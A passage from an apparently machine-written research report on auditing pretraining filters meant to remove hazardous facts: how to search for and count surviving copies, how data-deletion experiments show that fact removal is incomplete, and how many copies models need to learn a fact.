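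### Finding the survivors

Nobody can check every document against every fact. Search researchers have the same difficulty. Pavlu, Rajput and colleagues (2012) explain in *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* that assessors in large evaluations read only a small pool of documents. Zhai and colleagues assumed that documents nobody had judged covered no subtopics. They called this a strong assumption but hoped it would still allow fair comparisons between search methods. If auditors of a filter made the same assumption, they would count documents that survived the filter as successfully removed whenever nobody had retrieved them.

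Suppose an auditor has an 80% chance of finding each surviving copy in the ostrel corpus. The auditor has a 4% chance of missing both copies of the fact about vinegar, and a 20% chance of missing the only copy of each of the other three surviving facts. On average, the auditor would report 1.64 facts removed instead of one, and an R(0) of about 33% instead of 20%.

Using several search methods reduces these errors. An auditor can search for names and their alternatives, use embeddings to find paraphrases, and check for passages copied from known carriers. Searching only for sentences that name both parts of a fact isn't enough. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that removing such sentences from a Persian corpus didn't guarantee the facts were gone.

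Matching names can also produce false matches, especially when one name contains the other. Any page that mentions Mexico City also contains the word "Mexico", so a program would count it as a possible statement that Mexico City is the capital of Mexico. Sindlinger and colleagues dropped such facts from their experiments. An auditor can't drop a hazardous fact just because it is hard to search for, so they would need an entity linker or a judge that reads the page.

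The search also shouldn't depend on the hazard filter's own classifier. *DETER* warns that when one classifier both selects the training data and defines the test sets, the two may share blind spots. The problem would be worse in an audit, because the surviving documents are those the classifier rated safe, and searching with it again would miss most of them.

A better classifier could find more, but running one over the whole corpus may take too much computation. Yandex estimated that its largest classifier, with 8 billion parameters, would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours to process everything. The team first used less demanding models to eliminate most of the corpus, so the largest one processed only about 5% of the documents. This cut the computation by more than a factor of ten. The team's two larger classifiers had similar accuracy scores but ranked documents quite differently, which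 is another reason to search with more than one method.

An auditor can estimate how many carriers the search missed by sampling the remaining documents. *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) describes a contest that measured how well systems found nearly all relevant documents. Independent assessors read a random sample in which some documents had a higher chance of selection than others. An auditor could sample suspicious documents more heavily and correct for this in the estimate. If documents of one type have a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection, each carrier found among them represents about 1,000 carriers of that type.

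Sampling can estimate the total number of missed carriers, but it can't show that a particular fact is gone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered corpus had about 375 million documents. If five of them stated a fact, a simple random sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1-in-7,500 chance of including at least one of them.

### Judging, merging and counting

A page on the right subject may not state the fact. The Tencent team looked up 1,000 factual questions in its Wikipedia corpus. The corpus had the relevant article for 776 of them, but for 221 of those, the team couldn't verify that the article contained the answer. A person or a language model therefore has to check whether each candidate page states the fact.

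The instructions for the judge can bias the result. The Tencent team told its judge to choose "not covered" when in doubt and to reject any loss of precision, such as a year in place of a full date. This suits a developer who wants to preserve exact facts, but in a hazard audit it would make removal look more complete than it was. If the listed fact is that ostrel needs 30 millilitres of vinegar per litre of water, a page that recommends "a good splash" wouldn't count as a survivor, though a dyer could probably work from it. An auditor should count doubtful cases as survivors, or at least report them separately.

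Language models may be too strict even without such a rule. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to list nuggets and check whether answers contained them, then compared the results with human assessments. The model appeared stricter than people about what counted as a match. Automatic and human scores agreed well for whole systems but less well for individual topics. A model might therefore estimate the overall share of facts removed fairly accurately and still be wrong about many particular facts.

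Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (2008), in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, allowed for assessors who mistakenly found a nugget in a document, but assumed that assessors were always right when they found none. They acknowledged that this was a crude approximation. It would be a poor one for a filter audit, because when an assessor overlooks a fact in a document, the audit misses a copy that the filter failed to remove.

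R(0) is also very sensitive to the opposite error, counting a document as a survivor when it doesn't state the fact. The Tencent team checked 100 of its judge's decisions and agreed with 96. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 4% of the documents that don't state a fact, and the search retrieves 50 such documents for each fact. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge reports at least one false survivor for any given fact. A filter that removed every document stating a listed fact would then appear to have failed on most of the list. Having people reread the documents whenever a fact has only a few apparent survivors would correct this.

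An auditor should merge duplicates after judging the pages, because near-duplicates don't always state the same facts. If the auditor merges them first, a surviving page can disappear from the count, and removal will look better than it was. Merging pages that aren't duplicates has the same effect on R*(t) when t is one or more. Failing to recognize duplicates makes removal look worse. Clarke and colleagues argued that deleting duplicates from a test collection "merely sweeps the problem under the rug". An auditor can avoid this by reporting the counts before and after merging.

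The final count should cover the text the model will train on. If the auditor counts too early, later quality filters may remove some of the surviving statements of a fact, and removal will look worse than it was. An early count can also miss copies made afterward. The Tencent team turned 6.7 million articles into 142 million training samples, or about 21 per article, so a single surviving article could produce many more statements of the same fact after the audit.

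### How finely to divide knowledge

Zhai and colleagues admitted that deciding how broad a subtopic should be is "inevitably vague and subjective". The same is true of deciding how broad a fact should be, and that decision can completely change the result.

Suppose the only surviving page about ostrel says to add vinegar but doesn't say how much. If the list contains only the fact that ostrel needs vinegar, R(0) is 0%. If it lists the need for vinegar and the amount separately, R(0) is 50%. If it combines them into one fact, R(0) is 100% because no surviving page states the whole fact.

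Pradeep and colleagues' examples show how this can happen. They scored an answer about African rulers' role in the Atlantic slave trade against two lists of nuggets. The list written by a language model included the broad claim that rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans, which the answer supported. The list edited by people had separate nuggets for selling war captives, criminals and debtors, none of which the answer supported. Of the five nuggets shown from each list, the answer fully supported two on the model's list and one on the edited list.

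Splitting only some facts more finely can also distort the average. If an auditor splits the wavelength fact in the ostrel corpus into four, all with the same four carriers, R(0) rises from 20% to 50% because four of the eight facts now have no survivors. Splitting the vinegar fact into four instead would lower R(0) to 12.5%, assuming the surviving copies of that fact state all four parts.

A reasonable rule is to divide knowledge into the smallest pieces that someone could use, and to fix the list before looking at the filter's results. The auditor could also group related facts and report results for both individual facts and groups. If R(0) is 20% for individual facts and 25% for groups, the choice of unit matters little. If it is 70% for groups, reporting only one of the two percentages would be misleading.

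### When the list itself is dangerous

In a corpus, hazardous facts are scattered across millions of documents and mixed with errors. An audit list would gather them in one place, with expert-checked answers and procedures divided into steps. The audit results would also show which public pages still stated each fact. Anyone who stole the list and the results might learn more from them than from the corpus.

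A developer could limit access to the list, divide it among several auditors so that none has a whole procedure, and publish only the totals. But readers could not then tell whether the list was complete or how finely it divided the facts. An outside auditor with secure access could check both. Removing the answers would make the list less useful to a thief, but well-chosen questions can still reveal which details matter, and the judge needs the answers anyway.

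Using a commercial language model as the judge would mean sending the list to another company. The model might also refuse to discuss some of the facts. If the auditor's software recorded a refusal as "not stated", removal would look more complete than it was, and the error would be most common for the most dangerous facts.

Proxy knowledge avoids most of these problems. A developer could build a second filter for a harmless subject, using the same method as for the hazardous one, and publish the full list of facts along with every survivor. Other researchers could then check the searches and judgments. The result would be evidence about the real filter only if the harmless facts had similar numbers of carriers, in similar kinds of documents, to the hazardous facts. The developer would need at least a rough private count of the hazardous facts' carriers to know that.

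## What does it take to remove every statement of a fact?

Removing a fact usually takes much more than deleting the passages that name both its subject and its object. When researchers deleted such passages and trained models on the rest, the models still answered many questions about the facts. Deleting every mention of the subject works better, but it removes many times more text, and a model may still infer the answer from what remains.

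The evidence on this question comes from experiments, because counting surviving copies can't answer it. Researchers choose harmless facts, delete the text that seems to state them, retrain the model and compare the results.

### Deleting whole documents

Kandpal and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bands by how many documents mention both the question's main entity and its answer (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and picked 100 questions from each band. Finally, they deleted every document that matched those questions and trained a second model on the remaining text.

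The deletions removed about 30% of C4 to target the facts behind a few hundred quiz questions. Most of that text probably didn't state any of those facts, since only a third of the matching documents in a hand-checked sample contained the answer.

The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents. On questions with few, the two models scored about the same, because the first rarely answered them correctly either. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models learn common facts from documents like these, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing rare ones. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

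Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Rewriting History*. They studied only facts that a model had demonstrably learned, and they replaced documents with unrelated ones, nearly always of exactly the same length, so the amount of training stayed the same. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. OLMo 2's developers published the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so anyone can load a checkpoint, change some of the documents that come next, and repeat that stretch of training.

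The facts came from a collection called ParaRel, and each one links a subject to an object, such as France to its capital, Paris. The researchers used a cloze test, which measures the probability a model assigns to each possible completion without showing it the options together. They targeted facts that the model got wrong at every checkpoint before the chosen stretch, got right at the end of it, and kept getting right for some time afterwards.

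First, the researchers replaced every document in the stretch that named both the subject and the object of a targeted fact, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch. Accuracy on the targeted facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. They then replaced every document that named either the subject or the object, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, and the models didn't learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so the replacements hadn't damaged the models generally.

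Earlier exposure may explain part of what remained after the first intervention. The researchers altered only 500 steps of training for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. By then, the models had already trained for 1,500 to 3,000 steps on unaltered text, which probably stated many of the same facts. A developer who removed those documents from the whole corpus might therefore see a larger drop.

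But earlier exposure can't be the whole explanation. The models had the same earlier exposure when the researchers replaced every document that named either entity, yet they failed to learn the facts. Documents that named only one of the two must therefore have helped. Some may have stated the fact using a different name for the other entity, which a search for exact strings would miss. Others may have kept the models from forgetting what they had partly learned, or given them enough background to guess.

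Kandpal and colleagues' counts, which include alternative names, give some support to the first explanation. Among questions with fewer than five documents naming both entities, the number of documents naming only one of them didn't predict whether models answered correctly. If models learned much from single mentions alone, that number should have predicted their accuracy.

### When there are no two names to search for

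Many questions can't be reduced to a pair of names. Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to suppress answers to exam-style questions, such as what happens to the air in a party balloon when someone squeezes it (its density increases). For each question, they ranked the documents in a stretch of training by relevance and replaced the top 1,000. One ranking method, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the question and answer, giving more weight to rare words. The other, DPR, compares embeddings.

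The table shows accuracy on the targeted questions, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and test | Original documents | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
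| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

The researchers replaced between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents, but accuracy stayed at least 19 points above the baseline in every case. In preliminary tests, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made very little difference. Removal fell short partly because both methods find documents on the right subject more reliably than documents that contain the answer. GPT-5 judged samples of the matches from all the experiments and found that between 9.8% and 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the method and the set of questions.

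BM25 suppressed learning more than DPR did in all six comparisons. An auditor looking for surviving copies of a fact therefore shouldn't assume that a search based on meaning will work better than one based on words.

### Deleting sentences from a whole corpus

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, by a team at Linköping University, describes an experiment that removed facts from an entire corpus. The team started with a model trained only on English text and code, then continued its training on about 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text. They mixed in some English to preserve what the model had already learned. The model's earlier training included no Persian, so any deleted facts it could still recall can't have come from earlier Persian text.

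The test covered 500 facts about 437 subjects, including the fact that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. A native speaker wrote Persian test sentences, and the model scored the correct answer against four wrong ones. The wrong answers were deliberately hard to rule out. For a capital city, for example, they included the country's largest other city and the capitals of neighbouring countries.

The team trained a separate model on each version of the Persian corpus.

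| Persian training text | Share of tokens removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 0% | 46.6% |
| Sentences naming subject and object removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| None (the original English model) | n/a | 26.0% |

The last row is a more realistic floor than the 20% expected from random guessing. Measured from that floor, removing the sentences that named both subject and object eliminated about a third of what the model had gained from Persian text. Removing every sentence that named the subject eliminated about two thirds. The random removal left in place every sentence that named one of the subjects or objects, and it did not lower the model's score on this test. So the drop to 32.4% came from what the deleted sentences contained and had little to do with the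 smaller amount of text.

English copies can't explain the difference between 40.0% and 32.4%, because the two models scored about the same on the facts in English (52.8% and 51.6%). The model that scored 40.0% must have learned more from its Persian text. The team suspects that it learned facts by combining sentences, as when a biography names Einstein in one sentence and the next reads "he died in Princeton". Deleting every sentence with Einstein's name leaves the second sentence in place but usually removes the text that shows who "he" was.

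The team also looked at facts that each model got wrong in English, where help from English is unlikely. The model scored 30.1% in Persian on these facts after the first kind of removal and 24.4% after the second, almost the same as the original English model's 24.1%. This fits the team's explanation, but each percentage rests on only about 240 facts, so some of the gap could be chance. Another explanation, which the results don't rule out, is that ordinary sentences about a person help a model guess facts that no passage states.

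In another version, the team replaced each sentence that named a subject with a neutral one that used the same name. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when the team deleted the sentences instead. When the team phrased the tests as questions, deletion gave the lower accuracy. Differences of a few points between such models can therefore depend on how the test is phrased.

### Copies in another language

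The Persian experiment also shows that a model may gain little from copies of a fact in another language. The team deleted every Persian sentence naming the subjects but left the English text unchanged. The model still answered 51.6% of the questions correctly in English, but only 32.4% in Persian.

Some knowledge carried over from English to Persian. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. Transfer was stronger for subjects that were common in the English text. Persian accuracy was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and 46% to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even in the most common of these groups, with over a million mentions, accuracy was well below the 82% reached by a model that had also seen the Persian sentences.

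Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured transfer more directly. They invented 2,048 facts about things that don't exist, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They then trained bilingual models from scratch and inserted documents stating each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. If accuracy in language A rises by β_A for each exposure in A and by β_B for each exposure in language B, the value of a foreign exposure is

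100% × β_B / β_A

A score of 100% would mean that reading a fact in either language helps equally. An English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters scored 0.9%, and an English–Russian model of the same size scored 1.9%. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%. At 0.9%, about 110 exposures in one language help as much as one exposure in the other, compared with about 17 at 5.9%.

One cause is that the two languages share few tokens. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that every token had a different number in the second copy. Facts stated in one copy did not transfer to the other. When they made matching tokens share half of their embedding, the score rose to 82.7%. Foreign technical writing that keeps Latin species names or chemical formulas might therefore transfer better than ordinary text, although the experiment didn't test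 this.

These results suggest that the foreign-language copies a filter misses matter less to someone asking in English than their number implies. In an earlier example, a filter left an average of 0.9 English copies of a fact and 3.5 copies in other languages. At an exchange rate of 5.9%, those 3.5 copies would be worth only about 0.2 English ones. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from facts with many more copies.

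But if a model has learned a fact from Arabic text, a user can ask about it in Arabic and translate the answer. Weak transfer between languages is therefore poor protection against a determined person, and a developer who tests a filtered model only in English could miss much of what it has learned.

### Removing a document and removing a fact

Researchers who study machine unlearning have run into the same difficulty when trying to remove information from trained models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should have one strict meaning. If D is the training data and F is a precisely defined part of it, an unlearning method succeeds when the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained on D without F.

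By this standard, an unlearning method can succeed completely and still leave a fact in the model. If F is a newspaper story that says the dye ostrel needs vinegar, and a textbook in D says the same, a model trained without the story can still learn the fact. A method that erased it would remove too much.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tested this on Wikipedia by training a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million articles. Each article had its own small set of artificial neurons besides those all articles shared, so the researchers could switch off an article's neurons to remove what the model had learned only from it. For comparison, they trained another model without the articles whose neurons they switched off.

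The truth ratio is the likelihood the model gives the correct answer divided by the average likelihood it gives several wrong ones, after adjusting for length. A ratio above 1 counted as knowing the fact. Facts that appeared in several articles kept their high ratios in the model trained without one of those articles. This is unsurprising, but it confirms that deleting a document does little to remove a model's knowledge of a fact that other documents repeat.

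Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the same point about images in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but its training data included personal photographs in which he appears, and it could still produce pictures of him. Someone who wanted to remove Spiderman from a model could delete every official image but miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would be more thorough but would also remove a great deal of unrelated material.

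Bogen and colleagues describe retraining without the unwanted data as the field's "gold standard." They keep the term in quotation marks because retraining removes only the data someone has identified. A hazard filter applied before training has the same limitation.

### Facts that no remaining document states

Even a perfect search for statements of a fact might not be enough to keep a model from predicting it. Ghosal and colleagues divided the facts that appeared in only one article by whether a model trained without that article could still predict them correctly. They called the facts it couldn't predict "unique" and those it could "inferred."

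Some of these inferences are probably simple. If the only article that names a Bavarian village's official language is removed, a model that has read about Bavaria will still guess German. Similarly, if other dyes from ostrel's plant family all need vinegar, a model may give the right answer for ostrel without having read anything about it.

The inferred group may also include facts that weren't inferred. The researchers used software that compares meanings to check whether a fact appeared in more than one article, and it could have missed a paraphrase. A truth ratio just above 1 is also a lenient standard, since the correct answer only has to score higher than the average of the wrong ones.

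*Connecting the Dots* also tested a harder kind of inference. The researchers gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Most statements gave the city's distance from a known place. All the known places were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed much about the city's location. When asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out a typical local food from those of neighbouring countries.

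A real corpus would rarely contain thousands of neatly formatted hints about one missing fact. The 2024 study concluded that models of the time were unlikely to manage the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the study compared them, and models have improved a lot since then. The conclusion therefore needs to be tested again.

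A model can also combine facts when it answers a question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) proposes a test for unlearning that accounts for this. The test maps the related facts a model still holds, and its confidence in each, then checks whether the supposedly erased fact follows from them. A fact can disappear from answers to direct questions and still be inferred from related facts.

This makes it hard to decide which facts to remove. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also forget that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the second statement stays, anyone who knows where the tower is can recover the first. If it is removed, every other sentence that refers to Paris as the capital should be removed too, and the list of facts to remove quickly grows.

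### How much text to give up

The first deletions lower accuracy far more per token than later ones. In the Persian experiment, removing 0.61% of the tokens lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Removing another 7.89% lowered it by 7.6 more points, about an eleventh as much per token.

Complete removal would have discarded even more text if the team hadn't avoided very common subjects. They did so after finding that deleting every sentence naming Iran, China, Russia, Samsung or Microsoft would remove about 6% of all the tokens. The amount of text removed depends more on the number of subjects than on the number of facts, because deleting every mention of a subject removes all the facts about it. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist removed a similar share of its corpus to cover a whole field of biology in which many facts appear in the same papers.

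The main harm in removing every statement of a fact is the loss of other knowledge. Deleting every sentence about Einstein to hide where he died would also remove his work on relativity. Doing the same for a dangerous microbe would remove the symptoms it causes and their treatment, along with anything a weapon-maker could use. The amount of text lost may matter less, since randomly removing almost as much Persian text did not lower the test score.

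Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, broke the link between names and the facts about them without deleting the text. They replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other entities with placeholders such as "PERSON184" and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on the result. The numbering restarted in each document, so a model couldn't connect facts about the same person across documents. The models did little better than chance on factual questions without supporting text, but did as well as ordinary models or better when given the relevant text.

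This worked even though the software missed an estimated 10% to 13% of names. If it misses 13% of names independently, both names remain in only 1.7% of sentences that name two entities. But if 1,000 such sentences state the same fact, about 17 would still be intact, which might be enough for a larger model trained on more text to learn the fact. Descriptions can also identify an entity, as "the 44th President" does for Barack Obama. The method as tested removes knowledge about every named entity, so a developer who wanted to hide only hazardous facts would have to apply it selectively.

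The rarer the words in a fact, the less other text a developer therefore has to delete to remove every statement of it. If ostrel appears in only 100 documents, a developer can delete them all and lose almost nothing else. The developer doesn't need to delete every document that mentions vinegar, because a statement about ostrel and vinegar has to refer to ostrel somehow. The hardest cases are procedures that involve only common materials and ordinary techniques. They have no rare name to search for, and a developer would want to keep many of the documents that explain them.

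## Do models learn the facts that survive an imperfect filter?

Models often don't learn a fact when only a few copies of it survive the filter. A language model usually has to train on many copies of a fact before it can answer questions about it, so counting the surviving copies can make a filter look worse than it is. Models trained on filtered text score much lower on the filtered subject, even though the filters missed some documents. But most of the models tested so far are small, and nobody has checked whether the facts they can still reproduce are the ones with surviving copies.

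### How filtered models score

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered text and several others on filtered versions. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions about proxy knowledge, using a cloze test and a "robust" multiple-choice test. The multiple-choice test showed the model all four options but left out the questions that were easiest to guess.

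| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the later stage | Cloze | Robust multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.34% | 42.97% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.44% | 35.37% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 26.77% | 33.99% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.74% | 35.25% |
| Random guessing | | 25% | 25% |

If a model has learned a share k of the answers and picks at random among the four options on the other questions, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so k is roughly (score − 0.25)/0.75. By this estimate, the unfiltered model had learned about 15% of the answers on the cloze test, or 160 out of 1,076, and the model filtered with the blocklist alone had learned none. These estimates are imprecise, since a model that had learned about 30 of the answers could still score 24.44% by chance.

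These results support the view that a model does not necessarily learn a fact when a copy of it survives the filter. The blocklist missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in its test sets, and probably a larger share of those written in plainer language. Copies of some hazardous facts almost certainly remained in the corpus, yet the model showed no sign of having learned them.

The knowledge also seems absent rather than hidden. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' scores on proxy knowledge didn't rise. Models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed by circuit breaking, a method applied after training, quickly recovered it after the same further training.

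But these models were weak learners. The unfiltered one was trained on every copy of every fact and still failed to learn roughly 85% of the answers. The researchers trained it only until it passed 50% on the full multiple-choice test, and they say it can't compete with other open models of its size. A stronger model would have learned more from the full corpus and might also have learned more from what the filter missed.

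### Why the two tests disagree

After filtering, the models scored about at chance on the cloze test but roughly ten points above chance on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models were using shortcuts, which are clues in the options that let a model pick the right answer without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the question.

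The researchers made the robust test by dropping the 405 questions that all three of those models had answered correctly. The remaining 868 include questions that one or two of the models had answered correctly. The published scores imply that the three models would get about 27%, 29% and 34% on the robust test without seeing the questions. Shortcuts could therefore explain much of a 35% score, although a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be worse at using them.

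O'Brien and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts when they trained some filtered models on deliberately false documents about biology. They hoped to reduce the models' knowledge further, but the models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach right answers, so the researchers suspect that exposure to biological language helped the models use clues in the test.

Gaber and colleagues found an even clearer case in their study of invented facts. A model scored 60% on four-option questions about made-up people with common names before training on any of the facts. The researchers attribute this score to confusion with real people or flaws in the questions.

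Filtering might also have removed text that teaches a model how to answer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 practice questions from other subjects. Both models gained about two points, and the filtered model remained almost ten points behind, so lack of practice doesn't explain its lower score.

Still, shortcuts may not account for the whole gap between the tests. A model that has partly learned a fact may rule out two of the four options when they appear together, yet fail to give the right answer the highest probability in a cloze test. Some of the 35% could come from partial knowledge learned from surviving copies.

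Neither score can show which facts survived the filter. Each is an average over many questions, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't count how many documents stated each answer before or after filtering. A correct answer could come from a surviving copy, related knowledge or luck. If the model answered incorrectly, the filter may have removed every copy of the fact, or dozens may have remained and the model didn't learn it.

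The study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic leaves the same question open. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The margin above the 25% expected by chance shrank by about a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They saw no significant loss in other abilities.

The other two thirds could come from hazardous documents that the classifier missed, harmless documents that contain the answers, or shortcuts. The team read samples of the flagged documents and agreed that they were harmful. This checked the filter's precision but couldn't show how much the filter had missed.

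### Why a few copies may not be enough

A model starts to forget a fact soon after training on it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They inserted passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars, into the training data of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each training step, they checked the probability the model gave to the correct ending of sentences about the passages. Some sentences came straight from a passage, others were paraphrases, and the hardest required combining several statements.

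The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. Forgetting was fast at first, then slowed. The model lost roughly as much of its gain between the 10th and 100th steps after an exposure as between the 100th and 1,000th.

If the model sees another copy of a fact before the gain from the previous one has disappeared, the gains add up, and eventually the model can produce the fact. If the copies are too far apart, each gain disappears before the next copy arrives. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". They propose that a model won't learn a fact whose copies are further apart than this, however long it trains.

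Suppose a fact appears in 100 documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens, so the model sees it once every 5 billion tokens on average. A filter with 98% recall leaves two of those documents, about 250 billion tokens apart. If the learnability threshold were a gap of 50 billion tokens, the model would learn the fact from the original 100 documents but not from the two that remain.

If this is right, the spacing of the copies matters as well as their number. Training on the whole corpus twice doubles the number of exposures but leaves the average gap unchanged. Repeating only selected documents, as developers do with text they rate highly, brings the copies of a fact in those documents closer together. A hazardous tutorial with a single surviving copy in the corpus is therefore a bigger concern if it appears seven times in training than if it appears once.

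Chang and colleagues found that, in most comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model forgot a passage faster after training on ten identical copies than after training on ten paraphrases. A model may therefore learn more from paraphrases that survive a filter than from the same number of identical copies.

The learnability threshold is still a hypothesis. Chang and colleagues estimated it by extending the forgetting curves beyond their data, and they expect it to vary from fact to fact. They inserted copies 100 steps (roughly 400 million tokens) apart, so the experiment doesn't directly show what happens when copies are hundreds of billions of tokens apart. Timing could also matter, because a model has little time to forget a copy that comes near the end of training.

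### How many copies does a model need?

Two newer studies found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a fact, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that named both its subject and its object. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the logarithm of this count had a 0.93 correlation with the chance of a correct answer.

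They also looked for the number of matching documents that best separated the facts the model got right from those it got wrong. In English it was 108, and the model got only seven facts right with fewer than that. A model may not need 108 copies of a fact, because some of the matching documents won't have stated it. The cut-off also predicted the result correctly only 82% of the time, barely better than always predicting success, since the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly. In other languages, the best cut-off ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic.

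Because Gaber and colleagues invented the facts, they could count exposures exactly. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on four-option questions about invented things rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%. Most of the increase came within the first 300 exposures, and accuracy levelled off at around 1,000.

If accuracy follows a logarithmic curve, rising by b points for every tenfold increase in copies, a filter with 98% recall lowers it by 1.7b points, because the filter divides the number of copies by 50 and the base-10 logarithm of 50 is 1.7. If b is 20, accuracy falls by 34 points. Raising recall to 99.8% would leave a tenth as many copies and lower accuracy by another 20 points.

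This works only on the rising part of the curve. In Gaber and colleagues' models, a fact with 50,000 carriers would still have about 1,000 after a filter with 98% recall, and the model would learn it almost as well as it would without the filter. A fact with 100 carriers would have two left, probably too few for such a small model to learn it. An imperfect filter may therefore remove much of a model's knowledge of rare and moderately common facts but little of its knowledge of the most common ones.

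The number of copies a large model would need is hard to estimate. The 360-million-parameter models in the main experiments were trained on about 7.2 billion tokens, so 300 exposures meant one every 24 million tokens. Keeping the same spacing over the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 23,000 copies. If only the number of exposures matters, 300 would still be enough. Larger models may need fewer, since Chang and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one.

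### Evidence from filtering single tokens

The best evidence that surviving text matters comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, which compares removing whole documents with removing single tokens. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and wanted them to learn biology but not medicine. For token filtering, a classifier estimated how likely each token was to be medical. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't train on predicting them. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaced each one.

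The researchers expressed the effect as a slowdown in computation. If a filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, the slowdown is 30-fold. For the largest models, removing documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and replacing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold.

A token filter removes most of the passing medical mentions that a document filter leaves in. The difference between 30 and 7,000 therefore suggests that the models learned a lot of medicine from those mentions.

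Some of the difference may come from vocabulary. A model that is never trained to predict medical words will be bad at predicting medical text, even if it has learned some medical facts. Multiple-choice questions are a fairer comparison, and the token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on two of the three medical tests. Their written answers were also poor, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

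The same study tested how much a classifier's errors matter. The token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. The researchers raised this error rate by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random, then trained models with up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. Flipping 5% of the decisions, for example, raises the error rate to 0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.95, or about 15%. Small increases like this weakened the filter sharply. Once the error rate was high, further errors made much less difference.

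A logarithmic learning curve would produce a similar pattern. Raising a filter's miss rate from 1% to 2% doubles the number of surviving copies, and so does raising it from 20% to 40%. If the model learns the same amount from each doubling, one extra percentage point of misses adds far more knowledge when the miss rate is low than when it is high.

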